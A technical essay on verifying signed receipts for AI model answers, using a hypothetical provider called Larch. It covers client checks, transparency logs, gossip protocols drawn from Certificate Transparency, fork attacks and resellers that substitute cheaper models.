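Larch can combine the two schemes for evidence that has to last. It signs each answer with Ed25519, then adds the receipt's hash to a log. Larch and its witnesses sign the log's tree heads with ML-DSA. The user gets a small receipt at once, and an archive can add the larger proof later. Someone who breaks Ed25519 in 2036 could forge a receipt with a 2026 date but couldn't insert it into a tree that the witnesses signed in 2026.

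## Checking a receipt on the client

The user's software has received the answer about the lease and its receipt. It has also received a full proof, because this is its first answer from entry 7,311. It still has the request and nonce it sent, and the tree head it received on Monday, when Larch's log had 9,940 entries. The request referred to that tree head, so Larch also sent a consistency proof.

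### The checks in order

1. Match the nonce and the request hash. The receipt has to contain the nonce 9ae40d72…, which the software generated for this question. A different nonce means that the receipt belongs to another exchange. The software also hashes its copy of the request and expects 08b3d96f…. A different value means that Larch answered a different request, perhaps because a reseller shortened the lease.
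2. Recompute the response hash. The answer has to produce f6417ce2…. If it doesn't, someone changed the answer after Larch signed it, or part of it got lost on the way.
3. Verify the receipt's signature. The software finds key 2026-q4-03 among the keys it already accepts as Larch's and confirms that the key was valid at 15:42. An unknown key may only mean that the software's list is out of date, so it should refresh the list once and try again. A bad signature under a known key means that someone forged or altered the receipt.
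4. Verify the tree head. It needs the signature of Larch's log, cosignatures from two of the three witnesses in the client's policy, and the same size and root hash as the receipt. If one cosignature is missing, a witness may be offline, or Larch may have made this tree head for a single user. The software can't tell which, so it treats the entry as unconfirmed and tries again later.
5. Verify inclusion. Starting from the entry hash 5d1f8a0c…, the 14 hashes in the proof have to lead to the root c28e4b71…. If they don't, the proof may be damaged, and the software asks for another. If no proof works, anyone can download all 10,000 entry hashes, rebuild the tree and show that Larch signed a reference to an entry that isn't there.
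6. Check the tree head's age. The witnesses dated their cosignatures 09:00 that morning. Larch publishes a tree head every day, so the software accepts anything less than two days old. An older one still proves that the log contains the entry, but Larch may be hiding a later entry that withdraws it.
7. Check consistency with the stored tree head. The proof from 9,940 entries to 10,000 takes 11 hashes. If the new tree head is the smaller one, perhaps because one of Larch's servers lags behind, the software runs the check in the other direction. If no proof connects the two, Larch has signed two different histories, and the software keeps both tree heads as evidence.
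8. Read or compare the entry. A company's software looks for the entry hash in its list of tested configurations. A consumer app can fetch the entry's text, confirm that it matches the hash, and show the label and date. If the hash isn't in the company's list, the receipt is sound but Larch served a configuration that the company hasn't approved.

A wrong nonce, a changed answer or a bad signature means the software can't attribute the answer to Larch. If one of steps 4 to 7 fails, Larch signed the answer, but there is a problem with its log or the proof.

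The software should finish the signature check in step 3 before it explains a mismatch found in step 1 or 2. If a faulty gateway garbled the request hash in a genuine receipt, step 1 alone would suggest that someone had changed the question. The failed signature check shows that the receipt itself is damaged. Flores avoids this confusion by comparing the request hash last.

If Larch streams the answer, the software can apply every step except the second to the first signature. The software should also save the time the response arrived, because Flores measures the receipt's age from that time. Someone who repeats the check on a stored answer a year later will then get the same result.

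### Where the first keys come from

Steps 3 and 4 work only if the client had trusted keys before the response arrived. For Larch, the client needs five: the long-lived key that certifies the server keys, the log's key and the keys of the three witnesses. With Ed25519, these keys take up 160 bytes in total. The client can accept every other key, including 2026-q4-03, because one of these five certifies it.

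The simplest way to deliver the five keys is to include them in the software. Valsorda does this for the keyserver, where users can substitute their own keys. A company could also write the keys into its contract with Larch.

Downloading the keys from the provider's own server at the moment of checking is much weaker. Suppose a fraudster sets up larch-api.example and answers questions with a cheap model. The user's software downloads the key list from that address and uses the fraudster's key to verify the fraudster's receipt, so every check passes. An intruder on Larch's real web server could likewise replace the answer and the key list together. Larch itself could give one user a special key and later deny that it ever belonged to Larch.

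Guan therefore requires a separate reason to trust a signer, such as a list of accepted signers, a rule that ties the signer to the service's address, or a key the client has already stored. The address rule wouldn't protect someone who had signed up at larch-api.example, because the fraudster's key does match that address. Guan also advises clients to limit how often they refresh a key list, since an attacker could otherwise trigger a download with each unknown key identifier they send.

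In Flores's scheme, the client must get the registrar's key independently, never from the same document as the register it is checking. With that rule, it doesn't matter who delivers the register. But no production registrar exists yet, and the reference software loads its register from the local disk.

Built-in keys go out of date, and the client needs a rule for when it can't get new ones. According to Google Chrome's policy, Google publishes a fresh list of certificate logs every day. A copy of Chrome that hasn't received a new list for 70 days stops enforcing Certificate Transparency, so that old browsers don't block websites that use new logs. Flores makes the opposite choice and bans the use of an expired register. Chrome's rule avoids outages but helps an attacker who can block updates for 70 days. An app for reading answers can reasonably follow Chrome and mark the answer as unchecked,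 but a program that pays invoices should stop.

### When no receipt arrives

A missing receipt is harder to handle than a bad one because the client has nothing to examine. A reseller may have removed it to hide a cheaper model, an old proxy may have dropped a header it didn't recognise, or the provider may never have signed anything. The last is currently the usual reason. Flores knows of no AI provider that signs its responses under the scheme, so a client that rejected every unsigned answer would be useless with ordinary services.

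AEX lets the client set a flag that marks a receipt as required. A service that can't supply one should then return an error instead of an unsigned answer. This works well with an honest service, but the request hash doesn't cover the flag, so a dishonest reseller could delete it and return an unsigned answer. The client therefore has to keep its own record that it required a receipt and reject any answer that arrives without one.

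Flores has the provider make the commitment, an approach borrowed from email. Mail servers sign messages (DKIM), and domains publish which servers may send their mail (SPF) and what to do with mail that fails these checks (DMARC). In AIRP, the provider publishes a sealing policy of "all" or "none" in both the register and its DNS record. If the policy is "all", the client treats an unsigned answer as a downgrade, since someone may have stripped the signature, and doesn't attribute the answer to the provider.

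An attacker who can strip receipts can often interfere with DNS too, so the rules favour the stricter policy. If the register and the DNS record disagree, "all" applies. If the DNS lookup fails, the client uses the register's policy. Clients should also store the policies they have seen and treat a provider's switch from "all" to "none" as suspicious.

Such a promise helps customers catch a dishonest reseller. Suppose a customer pays for larch-large and the reseller forwards the question to Larch's smaller model. If the reseller drops the receipt, the customer's software reports a downgrade. The reseller can't forge a receipt without Larch's key, and the genuine one lists entry 7,305, the smaller model. For this reason, Flores has clients accept a valid signature that arrives through an unregistered address, report the response as relayed, and show the address. But if the customer's software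 treats the reseller as the provider, it applies only the reseller's own policy, which may be "none".

Providers also have a reason to avoid the promise. If Larch's signing service fails for ten minutes, clients reject every answer from that time because it looks like an attack. Websites faced a similar choice with Must-Staple, a certificate option that tells browsers to reject the certificate if the site doesn't send fresh proof that it hasn't been revoked. *SoK* (Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2022), a survey of ways to check certificate logs privately, cites a 2018 measurement that found the option on only 0.02% of certificates.

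The third approach is to show the answer with a warning. It requires nothing from the provider, but if most answers come without receipts, people will soon learn to ignore the warning.

| Approach | Who has to set it up | What happens if a reseller removes the receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Required flag (AEX) | the client, in each request | the client refuses the answer, provided it enforces its own flag |
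| Published promise (AIRP) | the provider, once | every client that knows of the promise rejects the answer as the provider's |
| Warning | the client's developer | the user sees the answer and decides |

A company system should require receipts and enforce that rule itself. A consumer app can rely on the provider's promise to send receipts, if there is one. Otherwise, it should warn the user only when the provider's behaviour changes. For example, if larch-large has sent 500 receipts in a row and the next answer has none, the app should warn the user, even though Larch never promised receipts.

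### Reporting the result

A single "valid" or "invalid" would combine a dropped connection with a forgery. AEX recommends eight result states, and the last column here suggests a response to each:

| AEX state | What happened | What the client can do |
|---|---|---|
| verified_complete | every check passed | use the answer |
| verified_prefix | an interim signature passed and the stream is still running | show the text but don't act on it |
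| truncated_after_verified_prefix | the stream has a signed beginning but no usable final signature | keep the signed part and ask again |
| truncated_without_terminal | some text arrived, but the stream ended without a valid final signature | mark the text as unsigned and ask again |
| unattested_or_out_of_scope | the response has no receipt that applies to it | follow the rule for missing receipts |
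| request_mismatch | the request hash differs | tell the user that Larch answered a changed request |
| key_unavailable | the client couldn't get the right key | try again later |
| tampered | the signature is bad, the answer has changed or the receipt breaks the protocol | reject the answer and save everything |

AEX doesn't use a log, so Larch's client needs a second result for steps 4 to 8. It could be "confirmed", "unconfirmed" (a proof or a cosignature is missing), "conflicting" (the log has two histories) or "not approved" (the entry isn't in the company's list). The client should report both results together, because Larch's signature on a receipt can be valid even when the log is conflicting. The client should also split AEX's state for unsigned responses into two, depending on whether the provider had promised a receipt.

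Flores warns that people may read a valid signature as a guarantee about which model answered them, and recommends wording that attributes the claim to the signer. For example, "Signed by Larch, which names configuration 7,311" is accurate. A green tick with the word "Verified" encourages the misreading.

### Who does the checking

Few people will run eight steps by hand, so a program has to do it. Phala, which already issues signed records, supplies a software library and a local proxy for coding agents that do this. The library first checks the hardware's statement about the gateway and connects only if the statement covers the gateway's key. After the application has read the response, the library fetches the record, verifies its signature, compares its hashes with the exact bytes sent and received, and checks the evidence for the machine behind the gateway. A developer who points an ordinary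 OpenAI or Anthropic library at Phala's address gets none of these checks.

The proxy checks each record only after it has delivered the answer, so a coding agent could run a command from an altered answer before the proxy detects the change. If the agent can delete files or spend money, the proxy should hold back every tool call until it has verified the final signature.

Ordinary code that the model's output can't influence should run these checks and decide what the agent may do. The model inside the agent shouldn't run them, because it can't compute hashes reliably and an altered answer might claim that the receipt had already passed. Flores, comparing AIRP with a scheme for controlling agents, notes that merely asking a model to follow a rule doesn't enforce it.

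A company gateway can check receipts on behalf of thousands of employees. It stores one set of keys and proofs, applies one list of approved entries, and keeps the receipts for later disputes. It has to check each answer before it redacts or reformats anything, and the employees have to trust the gateway.

When someone uses an AI service through a website, a browser extension could add the nonce to the request and check the response as it arrives. But the website's scripts can change the text after the extension has checked it, so the extension would have to display the checked text itself.

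Someone who uses Larch's own app is in the weakest position, because Larch wrote the app, chose the keys inside it and controls the message shown after the check. If Larch were dishonest, it could ship an app that always reports success. With a web app, it could also send different code to a single user for a single visit. The user therefore has to trust Larch to check the receipt honestly, even though the receipt was meant to reduce that kind of trust.

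Larch could reduce this dependence by letting users export the exact request, response, nonce, receipt and proof, so an independent program can check them. The app might display an altered answer and export the original, but the user can compare the exported text with the screen.

### What browsers check

Browsers are the largest working example of clients that check signed promises from a log, called SCTs in Certificate Transparency. Chrome rejects certificates without enough SCTs, and Firefox has done the same on desktop computers since version 135. Mozilla's *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* gives the requirement as essentially two SCTs. When either browser rejects a certificate, it shows the user an error instead of the page.

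Chrome checks the log's signature on its promise to include a certificate. *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020) explains that the browser doesn't confirm that the log kept this promise. Each request for an inclusion proof would reveal a website the user visited, so the log would gradually collect the user's browsing history. The proof also might not exist yet, because the log may still be within its merge delay.

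Chrome instead checks a small sample of SCTs in the background, using a Google server that knows what the logs contain. In the forum thread *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* (Wang, 2022), DeBlasio of the Chrome team described three settings in October 2023:

- With Chrome's Safe Browsing protection off, the browser checks nothing.
- With default protection, it makes a lookup designed to hide which of several SCTs it saw. It uploads the certificate and the site's name only if Google should know the SCT but doesn't.
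- With enhanced protection, it uploads these details for every sampled connection.

In November 2024, Chrome's engineers replied to Lehmkuhl (2024) with more figures in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*. The browser samples one connection in 10,000 and skips the 1,024 popular SCTs on a list it already has. Under the default setting, it uploads at most three reports in its lifetime. Most users' browsers would therefore make few checks or none.

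Lehmkuhl, a doctoral student at MIT, found a flaw in the privacy estimate. Over 95% of page loads go to the million most popular domains, so most of the SCTs that a lookup could refer to are unlikely to be the right one. Lehmkuhl calculated that the server could often narrow the lookup to two SCTs. DeBlasio agreed that the team had overlooked this but considered the loss of privacy small because browsers make these lookups so rarely. DeBlasio also said that the system worked for finding accidental faults but wasn't effective against a targeted attack. It had recently detected that a log called Sabre failed to include certificates on time.

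According to Valsorda, the standard download command for the programming language Go verifies an inclusion proof for every package it fetches. Larch's clients can do the same for every answer, using the proof that comes with it.

### Looking up entries privately

If a client fetches a proof or an entry only when it needs one, the log's host learns the configuration's name, the client's network address, and roughly when the answer arrived.

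Meiklejohn and colleagues compared ways to avoid this leak for certificates. The last column applies their main options to Larch's log, assuming that an entry takes up one kilobyte:

| Method | What the log's host can learn | Difficulty for certificates | For Larch's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask through a proxy | the entry but not the client, unless the proxy helps the host | the browser's maker may run both the proxy and a log | workable with an independent proxy |
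| Ask for a range of entries | a group that contains the entry | two logs that compare their ranges can narrow the group | 100 entries take 100 KB |
| Private information retrieval, a cryptographic way to query a database without revealing the query | nothing, if two servers with identical copies don't cooperate | keeping two huge servers synchronised; one design took about a second of computing per query | more machinery than Larch needs |
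| Download the whole log | nothing about the entry | billions of certificates | 10 MB once, then 100 KB a day |
| Receive the proof with the certificate or receipt | nothing, because the client doesn't ask | waiting for the proof delays the certificate | already the default |

Larch's clients can easily download the whole log, even if Larch adds 100 entries a day, though this would be impractical for a browser. The client can check the bundled proof at once and read the entry from its own copy of the log. It should download new entries on a fixed schedule, because downloading them after each question would reveal when the user had asked one.

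The client can also search its local copy for a later entry that withdraws the configuration, which an inclusion proof can't be used to find. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes a similar check for certificates in Firefox. The browser downloads a compressed set of all the revoked certificates in the public logs, updates it every 12 hours, and checks it locally for each new connection. Before that, browsers had to ask an authority about each certificate or maintain an impractically large list.

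Looking up a provider's keys can also leak information. In Flores's scheme, a DNS lookup reveals to the DNS server's operator which AI provider the user is about to contact. Flores recommends encrypting lookups, caching each result until it expires, and downloading the whole register instead of single entries.

Even a bundled proof can identify its user if the tree head is unusual. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that a malicious log could use a different tree head for each proof. A client that later requested a consistency proof would have to name its tree head, revealing which proof it had received. Larch could prevent this by using one tree head a day for all receipts and sending the consistency proof with the answer. A client that had downloaded the whole log could compute the consistency proof itself.

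## Comparing receipts to find a log that shows different histories

A client that keeps Larch's earlier tree heads can confirm that Larch has only added to the history it showed that client, but not that Larch has shown other people the same history. Witnesses' cosignatures provide much of this assurance, but some clients won't require them, and a provider might persuade enough witnesses to cooperate. Users can also check by comparing their receipts, which should agree about the log.

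### A fork that passes every check

Suppose Larch wants to give a journalist a configuration whose system prompt plays down complaints about one of Larch's investors. It doesn't want the configuration in its public log, where someone might ask about it. On Monday, the log has 9,940 entries, and the journalist has the same tree head as everyone else. On Tuesday, Larch adds 60 entries to the public log. It also makes a private copy in which entry 9,950 describes the journalist's configuration, and it signs a tree head for each version.

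| Day | Tree size | Root hash for everyone else | Root hash for the journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 9,940 | 8e02… | 8e02… |
| Tuesday | 10,000 | c28e… | 41d7… |
| Wednesday | 10,100 | 93fa… | b60c… |

The journalist's app checks Tuesday's receipt. The nonce and the request and response hashes match, because Larch did answer this question. Larch's signatures are valid. The inclusion proof leads from entry 9,950 to the root 41d7…, and the tree head is only a few hours old. The consistency proof from Monday's tree head is also valid, because both versions of the log start with the same 9,940 entries. The entry's text matches its hash and has the ordinary label "larch-large".

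A company with a list of tested configurations would have rejected the entry, but a consumer app has no such list. Cosignatures would also have stopped Larch, unless the app didn't require them or enough witnesses signed both versions. In those two cases, every check passes, and repeating the checks won't help. The journalist can discover the fork only by comparing this tree head with someone else's.

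Larch also has to maintain the fork. Wednesday's tree head for the journalist has to extend 41d7…, and if a server sends the public tree head by mistake, the app will find that no proof connects it to the stored one. Larch therefore has to recognise the journalist every time, for as long as the app keeps its stored tree head.

### What counts as proof

The user who asked about the lease has a tree head for 10,000 entries with the root c28e…. A list of 10,000 entries has only one root, so the two signed tree heads prove that Larch's log key signed two histories. Anyone with the log's public key can verify this without trusting either user. The tree heads don't prove intent, because a thief may have used the key or Larch may have restored an old backup. To find out what Larch hid, the journalist can look up entry 9,950 in the public log and see that its hash differs from the one in the receipt.

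The comparison is harder if the other user has only Wednesday's tree head. The log has grown from 10,000 entries to 10,100 by then, so the roots would differ even if both users had been shown the same history. Someone has to ask Larch for a consistency proof between the two tree heads. Larch can't produce a valid one, but it can return an error and blame an overloaded server.

*Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, 2015) describes two kinds of alarm for these cases. Conflicting signed tree heads are sufficient evidence, so anyone who receives them can stop trusting the log at once. A log that doesn't respond or that sends a bad proof triggers only a warning, which the recipient has to confirm by contacting the log. A bad proof is weak evidence because logs don't sign their proofs, so anyone could have invented it.

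Larch's public log is small enough for most people to copy. Anyone with a copy can compute the root at 10,000 entries and build the consistency proof from there to Wednesday's signed tree head without Larch's help. The proof needs at most 15 hashes and shows that Wednesday's tree head commits Larch to the root c28e… at size 10,000. The journalist's signed tree head gives 41d7… for the same size, so Larch has signed two conflicting histories. A refusal to supply the proof is therefore a serious problem only when the log is too large for most people to copy, as certificate logs are.

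Someone still has to act on the proof. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that past decisions to remove certificate logs took long discussions and an explanation from the operator of what had gone wrong. Browser makers could make those decisions, but evidence against Larch would have to go to its customers, a regulator or the press.

### What Certificate Transparency tried

Engineers call this exchange of tree heads gossip. The 2021 specification by Laurie and colleagues describes it as an active area of research and doesn't define a method. The most detailed plan came from Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter (2018), in *Gossiping in CT*, a draft from an IETF working group. It gave browsers three channels:

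| Channel | What the browser sends | Privacy cost | Who stays exposed if it is the only channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCT feedback | a website's SCTs and certificates, back to the same website on a later visit; the website passes them to auditors | very low, because the website already knows about the visit | users of websites that don't take part |
| Tree-head pollination | recent tree heads, to any participating website, which returns some from other visitors | low, unless a tree head is rare enough to identify the browser | users who don't fetch proofs |
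| Trusted auditor | SCTs, certificates and tree heads, directly to an auditor the user has chosen | high, because the auditor sees which websites the user visits | everyone without such an auditor, which means most people |

SCT feedback has to work even when an attacker impersonates the website and receives the evidence in its place. The browser therefore sends the same SCTs on several visits, on the assumption that the attack will eventually end. Feedback can also identify the impersonated website, whereas tree heads can only show that the log misbehaved.

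Pollination had a privacy problem. An SCT doesn't contain a tree head, so the browser first has to request an inclusion proof, which reveals the website the user is visiting. The draft suggested sending these requests through the user's DNS server, which already knows most of the sites the user visits. But DNS requests often travel unencrypted, so Nordberg and colleagues expected some users to turn this part off.

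The draft by Nordberg and colleagues never became a standard. It was last revised in January 2018, and the IETF now lists it as expired and dead. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a measurement in which at most 0.015% of domains had the proposed gossip addresses. The plan required website operators to install extra software to guard against a rare attack, and many operators are slow to install even urgent, well-publicised security fixes.

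Chuat and colleagues had tried to make gossip cheaper by attaching it to ordinary web traffic, with websites as go-betweens. In their simpler protocol, browsers and websites exchange tree heads and ask the log for a consistency proof whenever the sizes differ. In the improved version, each message contains two tree heads and the proof that connects them, so the recipient rarely has to contact the log. They simulated a year of traffic in 112 countries, with 0.1% of internet users (about 2.46 million people) taking part:

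| Result | Tree heads only | Tree heads with proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra requests to the log, as a share of secure connections | 8.58% | 0.0058% |
| Participants with a tree head from the last 24 hours | 74% | 70% |
| The same, with google.com as the only go-between | 67% | 64% |

Without gossip, fewer than 22% of clients had a tree head that recent if they contacted the log only for certificates they hadn't seen before. The simulation suggests that one very popular website could connect most participants. But it measured how quickly honest tree heads spread and included no forks to detect.

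*Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues, 2018) moves the work from websites to the network. Routers copy the tree heads that pass through them, and a separate machine requests proof from the log that they are consistent. The log's operator can't tell which router the request is for, and so can't tell which version of the log the proof should match. From 20 days of measurements covering about 3,500 networks, Dahlberg and colleagues estimated that a few well-connected networks could protect a significant share of internet users. The method can't help someone if an attacker controls their whole connection, and it requires unencrypted tree heads. Larch's receipts are encrypted in transit, so routers couldn't read them, but users could still request proofs from the log anonymously.

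Google chose a central collector instead. Chrome began sending it SCTs in March 2021, from users who had agreed to share extra data. That June, *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* (DeBlasio, 2021) announced a plan to include everyone who hadn't turned off Safe Browsing. Tom Ritter, who co-wrote the gossip draft, replied with two objections. First, an attacker trying to suppress a report might cause an error from Google's server, so the browser should try again later. Second, the lookup used 12-byte hashes, which are long enough to prevent accidental matches, but an attacker could generate SCTs until one matched a hash Google already knew. DeBlasio agreed that the hashes would probably have to be longer.

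### What changes when every answer brings a tree head

Larch's users avoid the problem that held back pollination because each receipt already contains a tree size and a root hash, which the client can compare without asking anyone for a proof. If Larch uses one tree head a day for all its receipts, everyone should have the same 40 bytes each day, and a year's worth would take up less than 15 KB.

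Clients have to compare all 32 bytes of the root hash, because Ritter's objection is stronger here. Larch writes both versions of the log, so if clients compared only 12 bytes, it could keep changing a harmless detail in each version until those bytes matched. That would take about 2⁴⁸ (280 trillion) attempts, which is feasible for a company with its own data centre. Nobody could make all 32 bytes match this way.

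Suppose that Larch shows a false history to n victims and that each victim independently reports the tree head with probability r. The chance that one victim stays silent is 1 − r, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance of at least one report is therefore:

```
P = 1 - (1 - r)^n
```

| Chance that a victim reports | 1 victim | 10 victims | 300 victims | Victims needed for a 95% chance |
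|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 95% | 299 |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.99% | 29 |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | 5 |

Random reporting works well against an attack on many people but badly against an attack on one person. The first row shows Chrome's sampling rate of 1 in 10,000. DeBlasio told Lehmkuhl that the rate would have to rise by several orders of magnitude to make a meaningful difference.

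Even a fork with few victims can be reported eventually, because Larch has to maintain it. If the journalist's app had an independent 1% chance of reporting its tree head each day, the chance of at least one report would pass 50% after 69 days and 95% after 299. Repeat visits don't help Chrome in this way because, as Stark and Thompson explain, it saves its decision for each certificate. A certificate it didn't choose the first time stays unreported while that decision remains in memory.

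The formula fails if the victims' decisions aren't independent. If 300 employees share one company gateway, and the gateway decides once for all of them with a 1% chance of reporting, the chance of a report is 1%. Larch could also choose its victims. Stark and Thompson warn that an attacker could watch someone's traffic, find out whether the browser sends reports, and attack only people whose browsers don't. Larch could pick users of its own app, which it can program never to report. If it deceived only people whose software never reports, the chance of a report would be zero however many people it deceived.

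Larch's users have less reason to sample. A Chrome report takes up about 6.5 KB and names a website, while a Larch tree head takes up 40 bytes and should be the same for everyone. If ten million clients each sent one every day, the collector would receive only 400 MB a day. The chance r would then be roughly the share of users whose software takes part.

Reports also need an honest collector. Chrome's users have to trust Google, which also runs certificate logs. If Larch collected the reports, it could discard any that incriminated it. A consumer organisation would be a better choice, and two unrelated collectors would be better still. Each should download the public log anonymously, as Dahlberg's machines do, so that Larch can't prepare a special version for it.

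The collector should publish a signed list of the tree heads it has seen. The journalist's app could then download the list and find on the first day that 41d7… wasn't on it, even if nobody else had reported anything. This works for a single victim, as long as the app gets the genuine list. If an attacker blocks the download, the app should mark the tree head as unconfirmed and keep trying.

### What to put in a report

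The first message to the collector needs only three lines from the receipt:

```
log          larch.example/configurations
tree size    10000
root hash    c28e4b710fa963d5b7160e9a42dd85f391c3a70b6e58fd24d40b1286a9f7e35c
```

The client leaves out the request and response hashes because they could reveal a short question or answer. It also omits the nonce and the receipt's signature, because Larch could match either one to a particular answer and account. It omits the exact time and the server's key identifier because they would help Larch narrow down the possible matches.

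Even the signature on the tree head can identify a user. Laurie and colleagues point out that a log can produce several valid signatures for the same data and give each user a different one. The client should therefore send the signature only if the collector doesn't recognise the root and needs proof that it came from Larch.

Larch could also tag people without creating a fork. It could add a harmless entry before each answer and give every user a tree head of a different size. All the tree heads would be consistent, but if the journalist reported size 10,017 from home and again from a café, anyone who saw both reports could connect them. Nordberg and colleagues limited this tracking by having browsers ignore any tree head more than 14 days old and any log that signed more than one tree head an hour. A log then had at most 336 current tree heads to use as tags, and Larch would have 14 if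 it signed one a day.

If a client receives an extra tree head, perhaps because Larch launched a configuration that afternoon, the client should wait for the next daily one, request a consistency proof between the two, and report the daily one. Larch learns little from the request because it issued the extra tree head itself. If no valid proof arrives, the client may have found a fork. It should then report the extra tree head, with the user's permission, even though this could reveal who the user is.

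The report can take three routes:

| Route | Who learns what | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the collector | the collector sees the tree head and the user's network address | an attacker can block a well-known address |
| Through a relay, encrypted for the collector | the relay sees the address and the collector sees the tree head | the two may cooperate |
| From one user to another | only the people who compare | they may both have the same false history |

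A relay suits most consumer apps. In *SCT Auditing*, a set of slides from Cloudflare, Heimberger lists traffic analysis as another weakness of relays, since an observer may be able to match incoming and outgoing messages. Meiklejohn and colleagues add that if clients reported only failures, they would send so few messages that they might need dummy ones as cover. Daily reports from every client would provide that cover without dummy messages.

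A company can report directly to the collector if it doesn't mind revealing that it uses Larch. If an attacker blocks the collector, two users can compare root hashes by scanning each other's QR codes. They should work at different companies, because Larch could easily give everyone at one company the same fork. Nobody can frame Larch with invented tree heads on any of these routes, because a conflict counts only if Larch signed both tree heads.

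Clients should also save reports they couldn't send. Chrome's first version tried to send each report only once. *Retrying and persisting SCT audit reports* (Thompson, 2020) proposed storing failed reports and trying again. An attacker might respond by flooding the client with new data until it deleted the evidence. Nordberg and colleagues recommend keeping every recent tree head so that new data can't displace any of them. A daily Larch tree head with its signatures takes about 288 bytes, or 105 KB a year, so a client can keep them all.

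### The attack that needs no fork

Larch has an easier way to deceive the journalist. It can add the special configuration to the public log as entry 9,971, with hashes of its parts and the label "larch-large, 1% trial", and serve it only to the journalist. Everyone then has the same tree head, and every witness can honestly sign it. Monitors see the entry but have no reason to single it out from the hundred or so that Larch adds each day, because they can see only the prompt's hash.

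Comparing tree heads can't expose this, but comparing entry references can. Suppose 5,000 users of larch-large report the entries named in their receipts on Tuesday:

| Entry | Share of traffic stated in the log | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 7,311 | 98% | 4,949 |
| 9,960 | 1% | 50 |
| 9,971 | 1% | 1 |

Staged rollouts and custom configurations routinely produce rare entries, so rarity alone isn't suspicious. But Larch stated that entry 9,971 would receive 1% of the traffic, which should have produced about 50 reports. If the 5,000 users are a fair sample, the chance of getting one or none is far below one in a trillion. Larch should therefore have to state the intended audience in every entry. If it had written "for one customer", the journalist's app could have displayed those words to the journalist, who never ordered a custom configuration.

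These counts are easier to manipulate than tree heads. Larch could invent 49 users, sign receipts for them and send in the missing reports, so the collector should count only people it knows independently, such as members of a consumer organisation. Invented users can't hide a fork this way, because extra reports don't remove a conflict between two signed tree heads.

The collector also needs to know that each report comes from a real receipt. The receipt's signature covers the request and response hashes, so the user can't remove them and still prove which entry Larch named. Larch could instead hash the private lines (the request hash, response hash, nonce and time) into one value and sign that value together with the other lines. The user would report the combined value without revealing what went into it. Outsiders couldn't guess the question, because the nonce is random and stays hidden.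 Larch knows the nonce and could still recognise the answer, so the collector should publish only totals and never pass on individual reports.

An entry made for one customer identifies that customer, so the client should compare its entry with other clients' reports before sending its own. It can download the report counts for all 10,000 entries and look up its own entry locally. At four bytes per count, the download is about 40 KB. The journalist's app would find that nobody else had reported entry 9,971 and could ask whether to send a report.

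Rare entries should be checked at a higher rate than common ones. Lehmkuhl suggested something similar for Chrome: sampling 1 in 2,500 visits to the least popular websites, which account for 5% of all visits. Chrome would then check those websites four times as often, while the total number of checks would rise by only about 15%.

The journalist can also check alone, by asking the same question from a friend's account and comparing the two receipts. If Larch selects the configuration by account, the friend's receipt will probably refer to entry 7,311. A real trial could produce the same difference, but the journalist would have a specific entry to ask Larch about.

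### Users compared with witnesses

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) argues that gossip detects an attack too late. By the time a client compares tree heads with others, it may already have installed malicious software that disables the comparison. An attacker who controls the client's network can also stop it from reaching any honest party. Witnesses avoid both problems because they check and sign the tree head before the client accepts it, and the client receives their signatures along with the tree head.

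| Situation | Witnesses | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Larch forks the log for one person | prevent it if enough are honest | find it if the victim's software compares with an honest source |
| An attacker cuts the client off from everyone else | still protect the client | can't help until the client reconnects |
| Witnesses help Larch | can't be relied on | can expose the conflicting tree heads |
| Larch logs an odd configuration openly | sign as usual | can notice that very few people receive it |

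Syta and colleagues tested joint signing with more than 8,000 witnesses under simulated network delays, and each round took less than two seconds. Adding joint signing to a certificate log server required changing 315 lines. By their calculation, a system with more than 3,000 witnesses could withstand 1,000 dishonest ones. Actual policies use far fewer witnesses, such as the three-witness policy of Valsorda's keyserver.

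With so few witnesses, users are a valuable check on them. Under a two-of-three policy, comparing the journalist's tree head with the lease user's would show that Larch and at least one witness had signed two different histories. A witness is less likely to help with a fork if it knows that users compare tree heads.

Larch's clients should require cosignatures first, because these protect a single victim without anyone else's help. Users should focus their comparisons on log entries, because witnesses never examine them. A consumer organisation could start with a web page that lists each day's root hash and the number of members who received each configuration.

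## What a valid receipt proves when someone lies

The receipt for the lease answer has passed all eight checks, and other users have the same tree head. The user knows that someone with Larch's signing key linked this answer to entry 7,311. The signed claim can still be false or misleading, and the value of the receipt depends on who is lying.

### Resellers who swap the model

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited shadow APIs, which resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they send requests. Many customers use them because the official provider is too expensive or doesn't sell in their country. The team found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers, including 116 that conferences or journals had accepted. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services.

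The team then tested three services with eight models each. A fingerprinting tool sent prepared questions and compared the answers with those of known models. Of the 24 endpoints (one model at one service), 11, or 45.83%, resembled a different model from the one advertised. Another three resembled the right model, but much less closely than the official version did. Three of the mismatches show how differently the services charged:

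| Sold as | Answers resembled | Price compared with the official price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | the same |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 1.09 times |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash, a newer model | about 7 times |

The tool's errors can't explain all 11 failures. In a trial with known models, it wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time, which would mean about one false alarm among the 24 endpoints. But Zhang and colleagues chose popular services that offered many models, so the 45.83% failure rate isn't an estimate for the whole market.

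A fingerprint can also match when the service is poor. All three services seemed to provide the real Gemini-2.5-flash, yet its accuracy on a medical exam was 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The team suspects the resellers had cut the model's reasoning allowance to save money. If Google signed receipts and a reseller did this by changing a setting in the request, the request hash would not match.

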